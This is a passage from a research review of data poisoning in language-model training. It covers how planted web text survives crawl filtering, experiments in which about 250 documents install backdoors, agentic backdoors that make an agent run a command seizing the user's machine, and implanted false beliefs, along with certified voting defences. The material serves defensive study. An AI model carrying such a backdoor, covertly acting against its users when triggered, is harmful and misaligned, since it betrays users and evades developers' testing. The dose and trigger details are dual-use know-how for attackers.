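The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%, but multiplying the figures for each stage gives 0.13%. A deduplication filter made no difference, probably because the rest of each page was different.

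The last three filters together let through 5.5% of the planted comments that extraction had kept, compared with 7.2% of the natural comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters keep or discard whole pages, and a short comment changes little about a page. For example, the language filter discards a Spanish page along with its comments.

Taken at face value, the two rates mean that filtering removes about 17 of every 18 planted comments but reduces their share of the surviving comments by only about a quarter. The lower count still matters because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages for 250 planted documents to survive.

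They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the *Olmo 3* data, but I would not rely on this comparison.

The 0.13% estimate assumes that an attacker could comment on every page where comments appear. In a larger count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments had a form open to people without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the estimate to about 0.03%. Wikipedia's percentage is a share of the data after most of the cleaning, while the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before it, so the surviving comments would make up more of the finished corpus than 0.13% suggests. Both estimates are upper limits, since no one could reach every comment form on the web.

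The simulation leaves out websites' own spam protection, which would block some comments. It also covers only one set of filters, and large AI companies may crawl and clean the web differently.

An attacker could not use advertisements to get poisoned text into the crawl. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots from the same crawl, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

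Suggested defenses for developers include filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages with open forms, and comparing snapshots of a page to see what visitors have added. Removing all comments would be simpler, but it would also remove the corrections that readers post under mistaken articles.

### When a model rewrites the corpus

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step by planting four kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, with at least 250 pages for each kind, and having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

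Random characters survived cleaning in 1.2% of the documents, and word-for-word repetitions of a question survived in 1.0%. In a third test, which paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and the content of the answer in 70.0%. Claims that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3%.

A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, including any planted false claim. It would presumably keep an honest mistake too. Paraphrasing is therefore much more useful against a backdoor that needs an exact string of characters than against a plausible falsehood.

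### What the surviving text does to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with planted statements. The statements favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Using 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies, they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to text favouring the promoted company than to the same text with the names swapped.

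Models trained on clean data preferred the planted side 52% to 55% of the time. The table gives the rise above a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1% planted, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
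| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the largest model, a hundredth of the planted text still produced more than half the effect. At the lowest rate, the effect also grew with model size. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage, the largest trained on 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. This is consistent with the idea that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data, but model size and amount rose together, so either could explain the increase. Even at 0.001%, the largest model trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, or roughly 10,000 short statements drawn from a set of only 40, so each statement appeared about 250 times on average.

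Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, used no planted text and removed much of the effect. At the 0.1% rate, it removed about 60% of the rise in the smallest model and more than 85% in the two largest. The remaining one to three points in those two could be chance, given how few comparisons the test used. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below its clean counterpart.

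These were opinions about famous companies, and the web has plenty of other text about them. A false claim about an obscure firm might last longer. A backdoor might too, because ordinary tuning data would not contain its trigger.

### What dataset maintainers have changed

Data can also change after a maintainer has checked it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could have altered ten popular datasets. When a dataset is only a list of links, the pictures behind them can change after the list is published. Controlling 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large collections would have cost $60.

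An attacker might need to change only a tiny fraction of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of one dataset, or 0.00025% of the total, and the attack made a model trained on that copy mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the two datasets they checked.

Wikipedia is vulnerable because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then preserves it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have inserted false edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to keep a real attack below that figure.

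For image datasets, they recommended publishing a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six datasets now have them, but three that came out after the paper's first release do not. The check also rejects many harmless changes, because a website that resizes a picture breaks the match just as an attacker who replaces it would. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from a 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, and malicious changes are hard to pick out among that many mismatches. The PyPI page for *img2dataset*, the most popular download program, lists the check as off by default and warns that some of the rejected pictures are still good. LAION (2024), which maintains several of these datasets, has also re-released its largest one, but to remove links to suspected child abuse material.

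For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in a random order, or holding back each snapshot until volunteers had time to correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia (2026), which runs Wikipedia, has since introduced a new export system and moved from two snapshots a month to one. Its stated reason, in *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), was to guarantee a level of service, and neither record mentions a random order or a delay for review. *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the hashes that come with the new files. These confirm that a download matches what Wikimedia published, but they don't detect false edits in it.

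Wikimedia Enterprise, the organisation's commercial data service, also gives customers a score for how likely volunteers are to revert an edit. The service counts ill-intentioned edits as vandalism but not wrong information added naively, which is close to the distinction between poison and natural noise. But the score predicts only whether an edit will be reverted, and volunteers revert honest edits too. In the service's own example, an edit meant to simplify one table cell has a 72% chance of being reverted.

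Neither remedy works for Common Crawl because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the web has no trusted original to compare a page with and no curator who could catch malicious changes. They suggest that developers could trust only what appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to reach more sites, but developers would lose every accurate page that is the only one on its subject.

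## Poisoning experiments at pretraining scale

Planted documents that get past a developer's filters do harm only if they change the model. The most direct way to test whether they do is to pretrain a language model from scratch on a corpus that contains them. This takes so much computing that only a few groups have done it. They added the planted documents directly to their own copy of a corpus, so their results show how much poison it takes to change a model, but not whether a developer would have found the poison before training.

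### How little text installs a backdoor

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments of this kind for *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. They then turned each model into a chatbot by training it further on clean data, first to imitate good answers and then to favour the better of two answers.

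The simplest of their four attacks was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the finished chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than unpoisoned chatbots. Zhang and colleagues then repeatedly cut the amount of poison by a factor of ten. The attack was clearly effective down to 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens.

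Every model in that experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the amount of poison and its share of the corpus always changed together. Souly and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus and repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

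The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The test compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. A rise of more than 50 indicated noticeably degraded text. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed at any size with 100.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these shares:

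| Model and corpus | Planted documents | Share of tokens | Backdoor works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 100 | 0.000065% | No |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

The attack in the first row failed even though poison made up 17 times as large a share of the training data as in the last row, where the attack succeeded. The share alone can't explain that, but a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents fits all four rows. In every run, the backdoor also appeared after the model had seen roughly the same number of planted documents.

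The threshold is between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, where 100,000 tokens were too few and a million were enough, although they used different documents and tested their models after further training.

### Count or proportion

A fixed count makes sense if the trigger occurs nowhere else, because all the text that follows the trigger then comes from the poison, however large the corpus is. A fixed count also fits Manoj and Blum's formula for classifiers. Halder and colleagues fitted power laws that use the poison fraction, but these describe average quality, not the success of an attack.

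Clean data could still weaken a backdoor, because all documents change the same parameters. But Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. In their main runs, model size and the amount of clean data grew together, so these two effects might have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text help rule this out, because the attack worked about equally well across this fourfold range of clean data while model size stayed fixed. Nobody has run the same test on the 13-billion-parameter model.

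A second set of experiments used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved at many points during pretraining. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the new training data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

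They also tested whether earlier clean training makes a model more resistant. They took copies of Pythia from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000-step training run and trained each on a few batches that contained only poisoned examples. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes in one training step. All three copies had a high attack success rate after four batches, even though the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

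The model needed more planted examples to learn the backdoor when more of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the backdoor depends on the number of separate training steps that include poison. In a web corpus, a few hundred planted documents would almost always fall in different batches.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers used software to search for a simple formula that fitted these results, and it returned

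attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the poison count. Solved for k, this means that the count needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to k. The formula is a better guide to this trend than to the counts themselves, because with the constants as printed it puts 80% success at 32 to 37 examples instead of 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well. For the pretraining experiments on Pythia, the best formula did not contain n at all.

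However, the required count is not 250 for every attack. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, cut it from 90 to 20. The pretraining experiments also covered only a 40-fold range of corpus sizes, approximately, up to 260 billion tokens. Applying their results to a corpus as large as *Essential-Web v1.0* would mean extrapolating by another factor of 90.

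If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, 250 are still enough in a corpus 90 times as large, and the larger corpus gives the attacker more places to put them. If success depended only on their share of the corpus, the attacker would have to plant 90 times as many.

### What survives later training

An attacker who can only publish web pages cannot control the training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In one run, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so the decline was fastest at first and later very gradual. The decline also varied with how they had mixed the poison into earlier batches, but they tried too few mixtures to say why.

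Fine-tuning the poisoned models on examples aimed at the planted behaviour, German questions with English answers, removed it much faster. About 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the examples teach exactly the behaviour that the backdoor violates, and a developer unaware of the attack would be unlikely to write them.

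Zhang and colleagues' other attacks fit this explanation. One was meant to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. It did not measurably survive, although the corpus contained 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Ordinary safety training works directly against this backdoor because it teaches chatbots to refuse such requests. The trigger still often made the chatbots' answers incoherent. Another attack, which made a chatbot repeat its prompt, including any private instructions it may contain, did survive. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than an attack written by hand. Standard training is not specifically aimed at removing that behaviour, or gibberish after a trigger.

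Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poison in the pretraining corpus could affect what a model does as well as what it writes. Their agents carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then put the models through three stages of clean training, the last of which rewarded them for completing computer tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

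The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, hidden in material attached to an unrelated task. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a real user's request. They ran about 1,000 test prompts 32 times each and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the command at least once.

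| Parameters | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single try. An average success rate as low as 8% per try can produce a figure of 92.7% over 32 tries.

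Without the backdoor's trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command on one set of ordinary tasks and did so in at most 0.06% of tries on another. Their scores on general benchmarks were within a percentage point of those of unpoisoned models. Ordinary testing would therefore not have revealed the attack. The file-path trigger worked just as well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

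Hu and colleagues varied model size while keeping both the amount of poison and its share of the training data fixed. Their results are therefore evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to this attack, but they don't show whether the amount or the share matters. Zhang and colleagues also kept both fixed, and saw a clear effect of size only for the attack that reveals prompts. The largest model in either experiment is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

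To find out how little poison would work, Hu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with progressively less of it, one model per level, using the rare string as the trigger. After all the clean training, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The last two figures correspond to about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect at 0.0005% is probably real, but it is far weaker than the 92.7% in the table, which was measured with the other trigger and 200 times as much poison.

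That smallest dose was 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. About that much text reliably installs a gibberish backdoor in a newly pretrained model but barely affects an agent after three more stages of training. The wording of the poison matters too. When Hu and colleagues put the same trigger and command in a different kind of document, the file-path attack succeeded on the largest model 3.2% of the time instead of 92.7%. The number of planted documents is therefore a useful measure only when the behaviour, kind of document and course of training are fixed.

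### When clean data strengthens poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data makes poison work, although most discussions of dilution assume that it either weakens poison or leaves it unchanged. They fine-tuned models on planted examples that all contained a trigger, usually the name Michael, and then added clean examples of the same kind without the trigger.

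| Planted examples | Measured effect when the trigger is present | Planted examples alone | With clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model with instructions to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0%, with 100,000 clean lists |
| 600 outdated bird names | Answers in the style of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9%, with 20,000 current bird names |
| 500 handwritten digits labelled 7 by mistake | Other digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5%, with 9,000 correctly labelled digits |

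The lists in the first row contain no German words. Earlier research found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. The second and third rows don't depend on this effect, so the strengthening is more general.

The result depended on the kind of clean data, because replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers gave 0% German answers. More training does not explain the result, since a model trained on the 5,000 planted lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture, also never answered in German.

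Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. When every example combines a list of numbers with the name Michael, the model can't tell which of the two goes with the hidden habit. Clean lists without the name show that the lists alone do not, which leaves the name. They describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that the trigger brings out is

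L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qm))

Here k is the number of planted examples and m the number of clean ones. The constant q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison in everything but the trigger. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 planted examples alone. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/k) regardless of the amount of clean data, so some minimum amount of poison is always necessary. In the experiment with lists of numbers, that minimum was about 500 examples.

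These results make it harder to say whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples determines an attack's success. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, German answers were most common when 30% of the lists were planted, and there were none when all of them were. Yet the same proportion could produce a strong backdoor in a large dataset and none in a small one. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the proportion did matter, including an attack on the data that teaches chatbots which answers people prefer. That attack failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

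A developer might test a suspicious set of documents by training a small model on them and looking for changes. Clarke and colleagues' results show that such a test can reveal no changes even though the same documents would install a backdoor as part of a larger dataset. The test's training data should therefore also include clean text of the same kind.

They did not test whether clean text strengthens poison during pretraining, and the effect is much less certain there. A web corpus already contains clean text of almost every common kind, so the contrast would usually exist without anyone adding it. But they also found that very large amounts of clean data weakened the effect again, once the average batch contained less than one planted example. Pretraining is far beyond that point. With batches of about two million tokens, like Pythia's, 250 planted documents in 260 billion tokens would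 average one in every 500 batches.

### False beliefs and the text that competes with them

A planted falsehood with no trigger has to compete with the other text on its subject. Zhang and colleagues tested such falsehoods in their fourth attack, using 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The planted text always favoured one product or gave the wrong answer. After all later training, the poisoned models were more likely than clean ones to favour the planted side on questions that had not appeared in the poison. If the poison was spread evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, more than twice what Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

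Medical misinformation is a more serious example. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), from the US government health agency AHRQ, summarizes a simulated attack that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 false medical articles in a day and added some of them to The Pile, a widely used public corpus. Replacing a million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

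The share of poison, 0.001%, is the same as in Zhang and colleagues' smallest clearly effective gibberish attack. The outcomes are hard to compare, but a 4.8% increase is a modest change in an existing behaviour, whereas producing gibberish after a trigger is a new one. The increase still matters if patients rely on the answers. NYU Langone, where the researchers work, reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoning. The researchers also built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

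Other experiments train a model on false documents after pretraining. This takes less compute, and it makes the competition between true and false information easier to see, because the model has usually learned the truth beforehand. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting a false belief typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible claims needed more. That is 8 to 40 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a gradual increase in acceptance instead of a threshold. The model accepted 8% of 40 false facts with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500.

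In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining models on pairs of true and false statements about the same facts, varying the proportion of each. When half or more of the text was false, over 55% of the models' answers changed from correct to false.

A model may still use its older knowledge even when a false statement seems to have replaced the true one. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on text that named the wrong capital for a set of countries, with 1,000 false statements per country. For comparison, they trained the same models on matching text with the right capitals. When asked directly, the poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in at least 95.8% of cases.

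They then tested the models with a guessing game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight cities. With the falsely trained models, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained ones. The poison also caused other mistakes. With one model, the rule found the right capital 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training, and most of the extra errors were cities the poison had never named as that country's capital.

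Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced some form of legal action, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of a small training set. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model then claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the questions did not mention arson.

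Those posts would count as natural noise in a web corpus if nobody wrote them to influence a language model. They worked as poison in the experiment because the researchers chose them and decided how many to include. They made up a far larger share of the training data than they would in pretraining, but the experiment shows that text can be effective in an attack even if it wasn't written for one.

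### What the experiments show about natural noise as cover

Dolma, FineWeb and The Pile are real corpora that contain the mistakes, spam and contradictions their filters did not remove. The attacks on models trained from scratch still worked, so an ordinary amount of natural noise does not protect a model. None of the experiments compared a noisier corpus with a cleaner one, so they don't show whether noise helped the attackers.

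The gibberish attacks come close to such a test in one respect, because garbled text is a common kind of natural noise and the corpora probably contained a lot of text that resembled the planted output. If one document in 1,000 were garbled, the largest corpus would contain 260,000 garbled documents, over 1,000 for each planted one. The model still learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and it did not produce gibberish elsewhere. The naturally garbled pages never contained the trigger, so they gave the model no evidence about what should follow it.

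A backdoor can work even if its trigger is not unique. File paths like those in Hu and colleagues' experiment can occur in ordinary web text, where something harmless follows them. The experiment used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, which probably far outnumbered the harmless examples. With only 250 poisoned documents and a common phrase as the trigger, the model might well learn the harmless continuation instead. Hu and colleagues tested smaller doses only with the rare string, so their results do not show how much poison a common trigger needs.

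For a false belief, both the number of poisoned documents and their share are relevant, but the share has to be measured among documents on the same subject. If a developer doubles the corpus by adding pages about other things, the 250 poisoned documents about the firm still make up 5% of the text that mentions it. If the number of honest pages about the firm also doubles, their share falls to 2.6%. Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data makes no difference to backdoor attacks, but this finding should not be applied to false beliefs without a separate test.

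A non-exhaustive search found no study that planted a fixed number of false documents while varying the amount of honest error about the same subject. Krestnikov's comparison of scattered and consistent errors in mathematical solutions came closest, but those errors were the only false text, so it could not test whether natural noise strengthens or weakens the effect of a planted claim. One of its results suggests what to expect. When models could learn to predict the wrong answer from the problem, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from about 5 percentage points above an even split to about 7 below.

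A researcher could run the experiment with the firm's founding year. The corpus would contain 250 documents with the attacker's year and 4,750 others, and the share of honest errors among the others would range from zero to the 17.7% reported for history. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the attacker's year a probability of 5% with no honest errors and less than 6% with the errors scattered across 30 different years. If all the honest errors gave the attacker's year, the probability would reach 22%. Comparing measured probabilities with these would show whether natural noise makes a model easier or harder to poison than the frequencies alone imply.

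## Defences that come with a proof

A certificate is a proof that a given answer would stay the same, or would not become a given output, whatever an attacker did to up to k training documents. The proof covers every possible choice of those documents, so it holds even if they look exactly like honest mistakes. The developer doesn't have to find the poison or know that an attack took place. Natural noise can still reduce the number of documents that the certificate covers.

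### A bound on the average loss

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a weaker guarantee. It considers a developer who removes outliers and then trains a classifier on the remaining data, and it bounds the average loss that an attacker can cause with a fixed amount of poison that must get past the outlier filter.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose a model trained only on clean data has an average loss of A on that data, and a loss of at most B on any example that the filter would let through. An attacker now adds poison amounting to a fraction δ of the clean data. The clean model's total loss, divided by the number of clean examples, becomes at most

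A + δB

Training minimises the total loss, so the poisoned model's total can't be higher than this. Loss is never negative, so the poisoned model's average loss on the clean data alone can't be higher either.

The argument works for models such as linear classifiers, where training reliably finds the lowest total loss. It also assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to predict test loss, and that deleting unpoisoned outliers barely changes the model.

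In one set of tests, Steinhardt and colleagues used a filter that was given the true centre of each class and removed examples far from it. On two image datasets, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the bound guaranteed at most 7% on one dataset and 10% on the other. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the many irrelevant features in text, which give an attacker more ways to stay within the filter's limits. A filter that has to estimate the centres from poisoned data is much weaker, and with 30% poison the error on one of the image datasets rose to 40%.

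Like other limits on average error, this bound does not protect a chosen input. A model could stay within it and still get the firm's founding year wrong every time. Steinhardt and colleagues set aside targeted attacks to focus on attacks that damage a model broadly. Their assumption about honest outliers is also doubtful for web text, where the only pages on many subjects are outliers.

### Dividing the data and taking a vote

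Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave certificates for individual inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number, assigns each training example to one of S groups, called shards. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding other examples can't change it.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, with a fixed order of examples and a fixed random seed, so that the same shard always produces the same model.
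3. Each model answers the question, and the most common answer wins.
4. The developer subtracts the runner-up's votes from the winner's to get the lead.

Adding or removing one example changes one shard, which changes at most one model and one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead falls by two. After k additions or removals, the lead has fallen by at most 2k, so the winner still wins if it started with a lead of at least 2k + 1. An attacker who publishes a new web page makes one change, but editing an existing example counts as two, because the old version may leave one shard and the new version enter another.

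The proof assumes that each planted document lands in a different shard and takes complete control of the model trained there, which is the worst case. It doesn't assume that the corpus is clean. If the corpus contains at most k planted documents and the lead is at least 2k + 1, the same procedure would have given the same answer without them. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate also holds when most of the models learned an error from documents that weren't planted.

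Certificates also cover backdoors, because they apply to a question containing a trigger as they do to any other question. The developer can check the lead for each question a user asks without knowing what the trigger is.

The number of shards involves a compromise. A vote among S models can never certify more than about S/2 changes, but each extra shard leaves every model with less to learn from. Levine and Feizi's results on two image datasets show the effect:

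| Training images | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote is wrong on more than half |

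Digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. Photographs are harder to learn, and beyond some point adding models only makes the vote closer.

The certificates are much larger if the developer trusts the images and suspects only their labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be split into shards. With 1,000 models, this version certified predictions against 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89% accurate. Pretraining text has no separate labels, so language model developers can't use this version.

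### Getting more from the same data

Several later methods tighten the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) trains several models on each example. It makes d times as many shards, each 1/d of the original size, and gives every model d of them, so each model still trains on as much data as before. An added example reaches d models, but there are also d times as many votes.

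This helps because some of those d models already give the attacker's answer, so corrupting them gains the attacker nothing. If 70% of the affected models vote for the winner and 30% for the runner-up, one example can reduce the lead by the equivalent of 1.4 votes in the original scheme, not 2. The share of test images with a certificate rose by up to 4.8 percentage points, but the method requires training d times as many models.

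*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change in each shard, rather than assuming that one bad label can take over a model. The calculation helps most when there are few shards. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* uses no shards and bounds the effect of poison on a model trained in the ordinary way.

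The largest test of the basic method on images is in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), which used 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, a vote among three models 35.9%, and a vote among 16 models 18.3%. With 16 models, the developer would lose about two-thirds of the single model's accuracy, and the vote could be certified against at most eight changes to the training set.

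Each of the 16 models had less to learn than the single model, so Wang and Feizi made them narrower. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model, but running them on 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

Voting also stopped some attacks that used far more poisoned images than the certificates covered. When 1,281 poisoned images contained a one-pixel trigger, the backdoor worked 67.4% of the time against a single model and 0.35% of the time against a vote among 16 models. Each of the 16 was trained on only about 80 of the poisoned images, too few to learn such a faint trigger. A larger black square was easier to learn, and with the same number of poisoned images it worked 99% of the time despite the vote.

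If the lethal dose conjecture is true, no other defence can do much better than voting. A developer can split N examples into about N/m shards, each just large enough to learn from, where m is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs. The vote then tolerates a number of changes proportional to N/m, and the conjectured limit for any defence is of the same order.

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture by comparing two possible worlds with different right answers. If the total variation distance between the two distributions of training examples is t, a learner needs at least about 1/t examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing about tN examples. The attacker therefore has to change more examples when the worlds are easier to tell apart, as the conjecture predicts.

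The conjecture also suggests that making each model learn more from its share would give larger certificates. Wang and colleagues did this by also training on altered copies of the images. They doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs without losing accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the conjecture may overestimate attacks on many inputs at once, because one set of poison might not be able to affect them all. That objection doesn't apply to an attack on a single chosen question.

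### Covering 250 documents in a web corpus

A guarantee against 250 planted documents, about the number that installed a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, requires a lead of at least 501 votes, so there must be at least 501 models even if they all agree. If they split the example corpus of 260 billion tokens evenly, each gets about 520 million, which is enough for a model of about 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

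Together the 501 models have 13 billion parameters, as many as the single model that the whole corpus could support. Running all of them takes about as much computing as running the large model, but training them takes about 500 times less, because each is trained only on its own shard. The developer gives up quality, because each model has only 26 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

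Larger corpora make this less severe. *Essential-Web v1.0* has 24 trillion tokens, which would give each of 501 models about 48 billion, enough for 2.4 billion parameters. If the number of documents a backdoor needs stays the same as corpora grow, the developer doesn't need a larger certificate, and the models behind it can improve. However, an attacker could plant more than 250 documents.

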